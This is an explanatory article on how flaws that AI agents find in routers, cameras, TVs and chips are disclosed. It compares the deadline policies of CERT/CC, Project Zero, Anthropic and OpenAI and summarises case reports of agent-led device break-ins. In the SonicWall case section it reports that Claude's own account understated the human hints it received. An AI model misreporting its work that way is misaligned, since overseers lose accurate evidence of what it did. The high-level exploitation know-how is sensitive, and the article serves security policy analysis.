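# Disclosing device flaws found in AI evaluations, and reporting their severity without the exploit

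## What coordinated disclosure is and why devices make it harder

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling a product's maker about a security flaw and publishing the details later, on agreed or announced terms. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the aim as finding and fixing flaws with as little harm to society as possible.

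Coordinated disclosure now matters to people who test AI. Laboratories, institutes and companies run AI agents (models that plan and act through tools over many steps) against real phones, routers and cameras, and an agent sometimes breaks in through a flaw that nobody had reported. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) wants to publish the result as evidence of what the model can do. To be convinced, outsiders need to know roughly what the agent got past and how much help it had, but these details may also help someone attack the device's owners, who stay exposed until a fix reaches them. Ordinary security research has the same problem. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, holding back technical detail slows attackers down but may also leave other researchers unable to confirm that the flaw exists.

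### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid. For example, a router's settings page might let a visitor in without the password. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to get the forbidden result. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as a short script that gets past the router's login and stops there.

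The last two are hard to tell apart. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a study of router and camera firmware by a team mostly at Arizona State University, defines an exploit as a proof-of-concept script. (Firmware is the software built into a device, which owners can usually replace only through the maker's updates.) Makers often ask for a proof of concept, the most dangerous document in the process, before they will act on a report.

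A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that remains in unpatched systems. Those who know of a flaw usually keep its details private between discovery and publication, a period called an embargo. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and the details are more likely to leak as more parties learn them.

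A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the standard identifier for a specific, publicly disclosed flaw. It lets everyone refer to the same flaw, but having one doesn't mean the flaw will be fixed.

### Three practices and the reasons for them

Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret, sometimes because a contract requires it, in the hope that attackers will not learn of it. Makers have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press. It is hard to tell whether secrecy works because, as CERT/CC points out, the flaws stay hidden and data on the outcomes are scarce. A maker can also fix a flaw silently, leaving it out of the release notes. CISA advises against this, citing CERT/CC's observation that owners are far less likely to install a fix when nobody has told them what it is for.

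Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw, typically with a proof of concept and sometimes without warning the maker. Its defenders argue that buyers deserve to know the full impact of defects in what they own, that publicity forces makers to act, and that it lets other researchers check the claim.

Coordinated disclosure sits between the two. The finder tells the maker about the flaw, proposes a publication date, and negotiates with the maker, sometimes through a third party. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes the terms because in "responsible" disclosure the finder sets the timetable and the maker has to adapt. CERT/CC also considers "responsible" too vague, because finders who have told the maker may feel they have done their duty even though users still have no fix. Attackers can find a flaw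 however well the finder behaves, but many flaws may never be used in an attack. Given this uncertainty, CERT/CC presents coordination as a reasonable balance of the competing interests.

Coordinated disclosure determines who learns of a flaw first and when the public learns of it, but not how much detail is published. When the embargo ends, an evaluator still has to decide whether to publish everything or withhold the proof of concept, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. Some policies partly address this decision. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, generally delays publication of full technical details for a while after a patch is released, so that users have time to install it.

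### An old quarrel about locks

Tay and colleagues open their paper with a question from the French naturalist Réaumur. In a 1767 treatise, before explaining how to open locks without the key, he asked whether he might be giving lessons to thieves. The paper leaves out his answer, which appears in Hobbs and Dodd's 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. He thought thieves were unlikely to come to him for instruction, since they were already "greater masters in the art of opening doors", and that honest people had to learn how locks fail in order to make better ones.

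The authors had a quarrel of their own to win. In 1851 A. C. Hobbs had picked some of the most trusted locks in England, and people were asking whether anyone should discuss such things in public. The treatise's defence is that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and know the weaknesses already, so secrecy keeps only the honest in the dark. It adds that exposure pushes inventors to improve. (Hobbs was also selling rival locks, which is worth remembering when weighing his view of the public interest.)

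George Price disagreed in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*. He wrote that the method had been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years but, fortunately for the nation's strong boxes, very few people knew it. Then, he said, Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers".

The two sides disagreed about how many criminals already knew. Hobbs and Dodd had a decent case that criminals already knew how to pick locks, since it was an old craft with plenty of practitioners. That case is much weaker for a flaw that an agent found last week, because the finder usually cannot tell whether nobody else knows about it or several attackers do. Price's remark about tools and fingers also matters more now. A Victorian burglar who read about the method still had to acquire the skill, whereas someone who downloads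 a working exploit needs little skill because it is built into the program. The old argument for openness therefore applies fairly well to a description of a weakness, but badly to a finished exploit.

### The five steps of a device disclosure

Tay and colleagues model the process in five steps, which they draw from CERT/CC's guidelines and from makers' published procedures:

1. **Discover.** A finder identifies a flaw in one or more devices and firmware versions.
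2. **Report.** The finder tells the maker, with a list of affected models that may be incomplete.
3. **Verify and patch.** The maker confirms the flaw, searches its other products for it and writes fixes.
4. **Disclose.** The maker and the finder make the flaw public, and the maker releases the fixes.
5. **Install.** Owners install the fix, work around the flaw or retire the device.

Device makers explain how to send them a report but rarely what happens to it afterwards, so outsiders can see very little of the process between report and disclosure. Some makers never announce less severe flaws. TP-Link, for instance, issues advisories only for flaws its own team rates critical.

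A flaw in Netgear routers, with a CVE number from 2017, shows how disclosure can miss affected models. The finder reported four models. Netgear accepted one, said the other three were safe, and added six more, apparently from its own testing. It patched one of the seven it acknowledged and left the other six unpatched because they were past support. Tay and colleagues found five more models, which neither the finder nor Netgear had listed, by running the public exploit against their firmware. They counted fifteen affected models in all, though this is an approximation because it includes the three that Netgear said were safe. Owners of the five unlisted models could have read Netgear's announcement carefully and wrongly concluded that they had nothing to do.

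### What sets devices apart

With laptops and servers, most makers and finders have settled on a workable practice. The finder waits before publishing, commonly for 45 or 90 days, so that the maker has time to produce a fix. This assumes that a fix will exist and that most users will install it, often within that period, and both assumptions are less reliable for devices.

Disclosure is harder for devices partly because outsiders cannot easily inspect them. Many devices are what CERT/CC calls black boxes at the network level, and few researchers can afford to buy hundreds of models. They can instead try to run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, but this often fails. Tay and colleagues got 3,569 of the 9,156 firmware images they collected running. Emulation can also produce crashes that would not occur on the physical device, so findings made that way need checking.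 A finder who owns one router can say with confidence that it has the flaw, but can say much less about related models.

CERT/CC's *IoT and CVD* reports that companies selling "Internet of Things" systems (everyday objects with network connections) often could not identify the third-party components inside them. A flaw in one shared component can appear in products from several brands. Makers also reuse their own code from model to model. Tay and colleagues compared two Asus routers and found that 60% of the functions in their web-server programs, including the one with the flaw, shared over 95% of their code. The public report named only the older model, which was past support, but the newer one had the same flaw and was still receiving updates in late 2024. A patch for the older router would probably have worked on the newer one, so ignoring the report left the newer one exposed.

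Even a finished fix may never reach the device. Laptop software can often update itself, but many devices have no automatic updates, so their owners have to install them. CERT/CC describes equipment that operators can update only during rare service windows or with physical access, and organisations that treat a networked device as an appliance and so never ask what software it runs. It also writes that makers of low-cost devices may set their prices on the assumption that they will "fire and forget", with no way to deliver an update and no staff to write one.

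Some products are also past support, meaning the maker has stopped issuing updates. Makers tell customers to buy a newer model, but many keep using the old one for years. Such devices made up the great majority of the vulnerable units that Tay and colleagues could find on the public internet. Under CERT/CC's guidance, the finder notifies the public once the embargo expires, whether or not a patch exists. For an unsupported router, this gives attackers the details when the owner has no patch to install and can only be advised to unplug it. Tay and colleagues want makers to end support gradually instead of on a single date. They do not conclude that finders should publish less.

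### Flaws in the silicon

All of this concerns firmware, which a maker can replace at least in principle. Other flaws lie in the chip itself, or in the start-up code that the factory writes permanently into it. That code is software, but it counts as hardware for disclosure because no update can change it.

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published such a flaw in two generations of Apple chips, which affects phones from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that an attacker can use it to make the phone start software that Apple has not approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* notes that the attacker needs the phone in hand. Paradigm Shift says it reported the flaw to Apple and coordinated the disclosure before releasing the complete proof of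 concept. Apple still updates the iPhone 11, as TechSpot pointed out, but a phone with every update installed still has the flaw.

In such a case, an embargo can give the maker time to correct chips it has not yet built and to warn people, but no embargo, however long, will produce a fix for phones already sold. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, likewise records that only newly manufactured Nintendo Switch consoles could avoid a flaw in the processor's start-up code. The same chip can also be used in many products. ITdaily's *Vulnerability in Qualcomm chips potentially leads to full system takeover* reports a flaw in start-up code that affects phones, tablets, car components and connected devices. The security company Kaspersky told Qualcomm about it in March 2025, and the details became public a year later.

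### Severity and difficulty

Severity is how much harm a flaw allows, and under what conditions. Difficulty is how much skill, time and effort it takes to find the flaw or build an exploit for it. People confuse the two because an impressive break-in sounds dangerous.

Suppose a home camera has two flaws. The first is that every unit ships with the same password, so anyone who has read the manual can watch any owner's living room over the internet. The second takes an expert two months of work with the camera open on a bench, and it only gives control of the status light. The first flaw is the severe one, even though an agent that found the second would have shown far more ability, because the second puts almost nobody at risk.

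Hobbs's most famous lock had a flaw that was hard to exploit and only modestly dangerous. He spent 51 hours over 16 days opening it, according to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, and few burglars would have that much time. In a reply printed in a later edition of Hobbs and Dodd's treatise, the lock-maker said that the lock was forty years old and that newer ones had steel parts in place of iron ones. By contrast, CERT/CC's *On the Internet of Things and Vulnerability Analysis* warns that even trivial flaws become potentially risky in aggregate when there are enough devices.

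The Apple flaw leads to much the same result on both chips, but the effort required differs. Taking control is fairly straightforward on the older chip. On the newer one, Paradigm Shift needed a long series of extra steps because of a protection against memory tampering.

Evaluators need different evidence for claims about severity and claims about difficulty. Readers can judge severity without seeing the exploit if they know what an intruder gains, whether the attack works remotely, and which products have the flaw. Difficulty is harder to show safely because the most direct evidence is the sequence of steps the agent worked out, which an attacker could follow.

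## The deadlines and rules that finders have set themselves

Organisations that report many flaws usually announce their deadlines in advance. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* recommends this because a declared policy prevents surprises, but it does not give a correct length for an embargo. Its answer to whether 45 days, 90 days or three years is enough is "It depends." Complicated flaws take longer to fix, and so do simple ones that involve many companies.

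### From 45 days to "90 + 30"

CERT/CC has kept the same deadline for 25 years. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told a security mailing list that from 9 October of that year CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch. The wording in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is still almost the same. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system, or not at all. It does not set a shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and it thinks a shorter one "won't realistically help the problem".

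Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used products, chose 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) gives its reasons in a list of frequently asked questions, last updated in July 2025. Its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting makers set the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Under the deadline, Project Zero had to publish only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. It also credits the deadline with a 40% faster response from one maker over seven years. (These are the team's own figures, and makers may have sped up for other reasons too.)

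The team has changed the rule several times. In 2020 it began publishing on day 90 even if the maker had fixed the flaw on day 20, as Willis (2020) announced. The change was meant to encourage makers to ship fixes early, so that their customers had time to install them before the details came out. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, the team saw no significant change in how fast makers developed patches, and makers still worried that details came out before most users had installed the patches.

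In 2021 Project Zero moved to "90 + 30". Makers had 90 days to release a patch, and if they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker releases a patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. A maker that missed the deadline got the extra 30 days only if it could promise a patch within a further 14 days.

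### Project Zero's "Full X"

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero returned to the kind of rule it had tried in 2020, this time with set dates for shortening the deadline. Under the policy, called "Full X", it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X starts at 90, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and falls to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Project Zero also dropped the extra month for installing patches and the 14-day grace period.

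Project Zero argues that large language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during the embargo, and shorten the time an attacker needs to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. It now assumes that working backwards takes no time, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If so, keeping the details private for a month after the patch hides little from attackers and may give users a false sense of secrecy.

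The remaining reason is workload. Project Zero used to negotiate with makers over whether a flaw counted as fixed, especially when the code was not public. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer do this for each one. It will still record whether a fix exists, but this no longer affects the date.

Three exceptions remain:

- If attackers are already using the flaw, a separate Google policy applies, which under the earlier rules meant a seven-day deadline.
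- If someone else has published the details, Project Zero may publish its own at once.
- The maker can ask Project Zero to publish.

All three lead to the same date or an earlier one. Only hardware can get a later date, and Google Project Zero says it will continue to grant that extra time on rare occasions. The precedent is Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design that it kept private for 216 days. Project Zero counted ten extensions in 2,103 cases up to July 2025. Four of them concerned flaws in Exynos phone modems that let an attacker run code on the modem from the internet, and those embargoes lasted 136 to 174 days. At that time the team said it intended to treat hardware and software alike, so a hardware maker can ask for more time but has no right to it.

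Severity does not affect the date either. Project Zero, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that severity changes a flaw's impact on users but not the chance that attackers will find it. The team adds that it reports only serious flaws anyway. The argument seems incomplete, because attackers presumably search hardest for the flaws most valuable to them, and publishing too early does more damage when the flaw is severe.

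Under Full X, someone who buys a router and finds a flaw in its closed firmware would follow the same deadline as for a flaw in a web browser. Firmware is software, so its maker could not count on the hardware exception. The maker may also depend on a supplier for the fix. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix but the companies that ship products to users have not yet passed it on. The Full X deadline would still apply during that gap.

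Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the product's maker, Project Zero also adds an entry to its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, giving the maker, the product and the dates. The team thinks these details are of no practical use to an attacker. CERT/CC, however, advises "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can find it. The disagreement may be partly about precision, since "a flaw in a phone's operating system" narrows the search much less than "a flaw in this router's login page".

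### Anthropic's 30 and 45 days

Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity, and after 45 days otherwise. If a patch comes out sooner, it may share details then. The previous deadline was 90 days for all flaws.

The other periods are as follows:

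- If the maker does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. It used to wait 30.
- If the maker is making progress as the deadline approaches, it can ask for 14 more days.
- If attackers are using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.
- Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the flaw affects unusually many systems.

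Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* reports that Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. A router maker whose customers install updates by hand could argue that its software is hard to deploy, though Anthropic has not said whether home devices count.

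The policy applies to open-source software, and to closed-source software only where Anthropic has "appropriate authorization" to do security research. Anthropic does not explain what counts as authorisation, and buying a camera in a shop does not obviously count. If an agent found a flaw in a camera that Anthropic had no authorisation to test, the policy would not commit Anthropic to any particular treatment of the maker or to any date.

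A human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it, and Anthropic labels reports that came from AI. The new deadlines don't cover findings that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic includes a candidate patch when it has the source code. It would rarely have the code for a commercial router, so the maker would usually have to write the fix itself.

The deadline depends on the flaw's severity, and Anthropic generally defers to the maker when the two disagree about the rating. A maker would therefore seem to gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium", an incentive that Project Zero's rule does not create.

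The policy is also unclear in places. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity complained that Anthropic had promised in an earlier version both to release details as soon as a patch appeared and to withhold them for 45 days. The new version has the same two clauses with smaller numbers. They are consistent if "details" means less than "full technical details", but Anthropic defines neither term, and it sets no separate date for releasing full details if a patch never arrives. Garrity also counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the affected makers another 30 days.

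### OpenAI's open-ended policy and its five-stage plan

OpenAI has set itself no deadline for disclosing the flaws it finds. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this a deliberately developer-friendly choice. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take makers longer to fix properly.

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports are private by default and the company usually publishes only with the maker's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maker cannot be reached or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It may also publish to protect its own interests, its users or the public, or to comply with the law. A security engineer reviews each report from an automated system before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from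 any of these rules.

OpenAI's policy expressly includes commercial software and has no authorisation condition like Anthropic's, so it seems to cover a flaw in a router's closed firmware. The maker could take as long as it needed, provided it kept working on a fix. If the router were past support and the maker refused to act, OpenAI could publish whenever it chose, and neither the maker nor the owners would know the date in advance.

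In October 2026 OpenAI proposed another process for critical flaws in widely used software. The proposal came out of two months' work on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes the plan in stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect others, such as hosting companies and firms that filter malicious traffic. Next they bring in governments, then a wider circle of distributors and operators. In the fifth stage, after the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

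OpenAI would decide which organisations to tell early based on each one's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret, but the maintainers have the final say. Some participants would get only signs of an attack to look for, and others a working proof of concept. The responders would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, or if slow repairs were putting users at risk.

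The plan is better suited to a flaw in a component that many router brands share than to a flaw in one model. Even then, it relies on organisations that can act for users before a patch arrives. Hosting companies can do this for websites, but often nobody can do it for a home router, except perhaps an internet provider that manages it. OpenAI has asked for views on how to fix old versions that no longer get updates, and on whether operators should use a flaw to patch systems they have lost administrative access to. Both questions apply to old devices, and OpenAI has not settled either.

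### The policies compared

| Finder | When it publishes | Does severity matter? | Extra time | A bought device with closed firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, fixed or not | It can move the date | Negotiable, especially if a standard must change | CERT/CC can accept or decline the case |
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report, fixed or not; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No | Rarely, for hardware flaws | Same deadline as other software |
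| Anthropic | From 2027, details after 30 or 45 days, or after a patch if sooner; full details 30 days after a patch | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for others | 14 days on request; negotiated for systems that are hard to update | Only with appropriate authorisation |
| OpenAI | No fixed date; usually with the maker's consent | No fixed rule | Open-ended | Commercial software is in scope |

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw in a home router on 1 March 2027. Anthropic, if it had authorisation to test the router, would aim to share details on 31 March. CERT/CC would publish on 15 April and Project Zero on 30 April. OpenAI would have no date. If the flaw were reported on 1 March 2028 instead, Project Zero would publish on 31 March.

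A patch changes the order of publication. If the maker released one on 21 March, Anthropic could share some details that day and full details on 20 April, ten days before Project Zero. If the maker released it on 25 April, Project Zero would still publish on 30 April, leaving owners five days to install it. Anthropic would have shared some details on 31 March but would generally hold full details until 25 May.

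Exceptions can move the dates much further. If attackers were already using the flaw on 1 March, both Anthropic and Project Zero would set a seven-day deadline, ending on 8 March. If the maker were making progress, Anthropic could extend its 31 March date to 14 April, whereas Project Zero no longer offers a grace period. If the flaw were in the router's processor and Project Zero allowed as long as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, the details would stay private until 3 October.

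### The dispute over 30 days

The main argument for short deadlines is that undisclosed flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic says it sees flaws rediscovered more often as models improve, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. If an attacker is likely to find the flaw within weeks anyway, a long embargo protects owners less and leaves them unaware of the danger for longer.

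Project Zero's point about patches is a good reason to drop the month of silence after a patch, since models can turn some patches into working exploits within hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. It doesn't justify publishing an unpatched flaw, because attackers then have no patch to work backwards from. The argument for publishing unpatched flaws depends on the chance that someone else will rediscover them and on the pressure on vendors to fix them.

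A deadline might have forced a decision on the PHP flaws. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known of them since at least 2024, but each proposed fix had drawbacks and the work stalled. The foundation blamed its security team's decision process and a lack of resources.

A 30-day deadline might also have exposed a large part of the web. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that a researcher found a way to exploit one of the flaws on 11 August 2026 and that the fix took until 21 October, 71 days later, because it required major changes to PHP. If the 30 days had started on 11 August, the flaw would have become public on 10 September, almost six weeks before anyone could install a fix. But even with the longer embargo, others disclosed the flaws on 20 October, two days before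 the planned release, and the responders then brought the release forward by a day. Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability* reports that Amazon also saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public and did not know how the attackers had learned of them.

Makers raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still improving their processes. A strict date would also push them to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people, and makers that could not meet the date might stop trying. Project Zero answered the first objection by staging the change over more than a year. It had earlier replied to the objection about priorities that the distortion would shrink as more finders adopted deadlines. That seems right if everyone's deadlines are similar, but a maker with fifty reports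 all due in 30 days still has to choose which to fix first.

In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the makers' objection fair, but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

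Silvanovich's figure is the best evidence that 30 days is feasible, but it covers only reports from Project Zero, which writes unusually good ones. Several maintainers who received Anthropic's much larger volume of findings asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, although many of those reports may have been recent. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch.

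We also can't infer much about devices from Silvanovich's figure. A volunteer project has fixed a flaw once it releases corrected code, but a router maker has to build and test new firmware, possibly for many models, and the owners then have to install it.

Project Zero's older defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker here. In its 2025 answers, the team argued that publishing them barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one part of an exploit chain (several flaws used in sequence) and turning it into a real attack takes a lot of skilled work. It added that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. But a single flaw that lets anyone past a router's login may need no chain, Project Zero now says that models have made exploitation faster, and a router that is past support will not get a patch.

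A short deadline is therefore easiest to defend when the maker can produce a fix quickly and the device installs updates automatically. Without automatic updates, a short deadline may still make the maker work faster, but the owner bears the risk if the maker doesn't release a fix in time. If no fix is coming, the length of the deadline matters less than how much detail the finder publishes.

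## Case reports of agents breaking into single devices

Several researchers have had to decide how much to publish after an agent broke into a device. Some released working code, while others withheld even the product's name.

*Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex took full control of a television in a test that the security company Calif ran with OpenAI. The security researcher Quentin Kaiser had an agent attack a Netgear cable modem, according to a summary by the training company PentesterLab (2026). Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes a security firm's attempt to decrypt the firmware of a SonicWall firewall. In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp spent two weeks of evenings having Claude attack the webcam, monitor, microphone, video-capture dongle and desk light around his computer. Paul Asadoorian and two colleagues at the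 security company Eclypsium have presented ways of using Claude to study hardware.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents found flaws in the firmware of real devices. It describes how the agents worked but does not name the products or the flaws.

| Device and write-up | What people prepared | What the agent did alone | Result | Maker told? | Published | Held back |
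|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung television, Phan | A way into the browser app, source code, a machine for building programs | Chose a flaw and wrote the exploit, with corrections | Full control of the television | Unclear | Technical report and exploit code | How Calif first got in |
| Netgear cable modem, PentesterLab | Hardware access, analysis and debugging tools, guidance | Much of the analysis | Working exploits on a live modem | Unclear | Kaiser's account of the experiment | Unclear |
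| SonicWall virtual firewall, Bishop Fox | The encrypted firmware, unlocked files from another version, analysis tools | Nearly everything, apart from two hints | Decrypted firmware, but no break-in | Unclear | Detailed account with code | Key values |
| Five peripherals, Schlarp | Firmware, update tools, the connected devices | Most of the analysis and programming | Altered firmware on some devices, hidden controls on others | Yes | Documentation, scripts and a working attack request | Details of other devices he tested |
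| Unnamed devices, Bajaj and colleagues | Analysis tools, test set-ups, extra equipment | Proposed flaws and ways to test them | An unstated number of flaws | Disclosure under way | Procedure and failures | Products and flaws |

### What people did before the agent started

Calif's researchers gave Codex a large head start. They had already broken into the television's browser app, so Codex began with that access and had to extend it to full control of the device. They also supplied Samsung's source code for the television's firmware family, a second computer for building programs, and a helper that got around the television's ban on unapproved software.

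Codex then did most of the technical work. It looked for flaws that the browser app could reach and settled on one in a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware. The driver gave ordinary apps access they should not have had. Codex confirmed the flaw on the television and wrote the exploit. According to Phan, nobody directed it to the driver or suggested the method. The test covered only the second half of a break-in, because an attacker would first need a way into the browser app.

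Kaiser gave his agent access to the modem's hardware, connected it to reverse-engineering and debugging tools, and wrote guidance specific to the device. PentesterLab argues that this preparation is still hard to automate, because someone has to obtain the hardware, extract the firmware and connect to it. The agent saves labour afterwards, when a researcher would otherwise spend days reinstalling firmware, waiting for reboots and repeating the same steps after each change. If so, agents make more devices worth an expert's time, but they don't yet let a beginner start with an unopened device.

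Bishop Fox tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a virtual appliance, in this case a firewall sold as software that runs on the customer's own machines. It gave Claude an encrypted firmware file and a one-line instruction to decrypt it. It also supplied the unlocked files of another version, which turned out to contain what Claude needed to recover the key. Bishop Fox argues that this was realistic because a determined attacker would obtain such files early on.

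However, one of Bishop Fox's senior researchers had already solved the same problem by hand. Claude did not have his solution, but Bishop Fox knew one existed and acknowledges that this made the task easier than original research. Claroty, another security company, also repeated its own earlier work when it tried Claude Opus 4.6 on an intercom. Such tests are useful because the researchers can check the agent's answer, but they leave out much of the difficulty of real research, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

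### Help along the way

Schlarp used his session records to measure how much he helped Claude. Claude worked for about 13 hours in total, excluding idle time, and Schlarp typed 98 messages, including those that only told it to keep going. The microphone took the most work, at 4.2 hours and 32 messages, while the monitor took 1.2 hours and 13 messages. He left Claude to study the video-capture dongle overnight and woke up to a working firmware updater, although he counted ten messages for that device.

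These counts do not measure the expertise behind each message. TechRadar identifies Schlarp as an Amazon security engineer, and he already had a reverse-engineering environment on his computer. A beginner who typed 98 messages might achieve much less.

Phan quotes some of the corrections but does not say how many there were. At one point Codex confused the television with another machine. It also tried to hand work back to the researchers, and once the television froze. Phan writes that Codex would have gone off track if the researchers had not steered it back.

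The SonicWall test shows why an agent should not be the only one to report how much help it had. Bishop Fox published Claude's own account, in which Claude gets past its worst obstacle by realising that it should change its approach. But the company says its researchers suggested the change after Claude had failed repeatedly. Claude did credit them with a later hint about a cryptographic setting. Bishop Fox is not entirely consistent either, and sometimes mentions only one human question. Session records like Schlarp's are better evidence than anyone's recollection, including the agent's.

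Bajaj and colleagues let their agent ask for human help while it tested possible flaws. It asked them to buy a device for capturing Bluetooth traffic and recommended brands and models. It then needed someone to handle the Bluetooth equipment so that it could install the capture software.

The same team needed an expert to help an agent exploit a flaw in Linux, the operating system inside many devices. The agent spent two days failing to get past a protection. The expert then found a way around it through an unrelated part of the system, and the agent finished the exploit with some further guidance. A summary that mentioned only the successful exploit would overstate what the agent could do alone.

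### False alarms

The firmware study by Bajaj and colleagues is also unusual because it describes failures. In one case, the agent reported a flaw in a device's Bluetooth encryption after finding blank encryption keys in the code. When the researchers made it test the claim, captured traffic showed that the device was not using that code, and the agent withdrew the finding.

When simply asked to find flaws in a firmware image, the agent produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong. It did much better when it first identified the open-source software in the image, checked whether known flaws remained, and then looked for new ones. Good analysis tools also helped. Large images still contained more than the agent could keep track of, so the team divided the work among specialised agents, such as one for Bluetooth and another for satellite positioning.

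The paper gives some numbers on false positives for web applications, but no false-positive rate for firmware. Agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and had run a proof of concept for each flaw. A second check by agents cut the list by half, and human reviewers still found many false positives in the rest. Some attacks worked only in the test environment, and others gave users access to data they were already allowed to see. Device flaws that an agent has tested only in an emulator need the same caution.

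### How serious the results were

The SonicWall test was technically demanding, and the manual work had taken a senior researcher several days. It produced readable firmware, which helps someone search for flaws but does not give them control of anyone's firewall.

Several of Schlarp's findings took less work and affect owners more directly. Four of his five devices accept altered firmware because they do not check who made it. He changed the webcam's firmware so that its green light stayed off during recording. An attentive owner might still notice that the camera was in use, because its head droops when it is idle. The microphone's mute light can be on while the microphone is live. An attacker would usually need control of the owner's computer before exploiting flaws like these, but with some devices, a web page could be enough if the owner gave it permission to connect.

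The desk light is more exposed because it is on the Wi-Fi network. It checks the origin of new firmware, but it accepts commands without a password, which lets anyone on the same network defeat the check. Schlarp demonstrated the flaw by installing firmware that changed only the light's name, which proved control without doing any damage.

The most serious flaw may lie outside the device. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the maker's servers. The credentials for his own vacuum gave him access to thousands belonging to other people.

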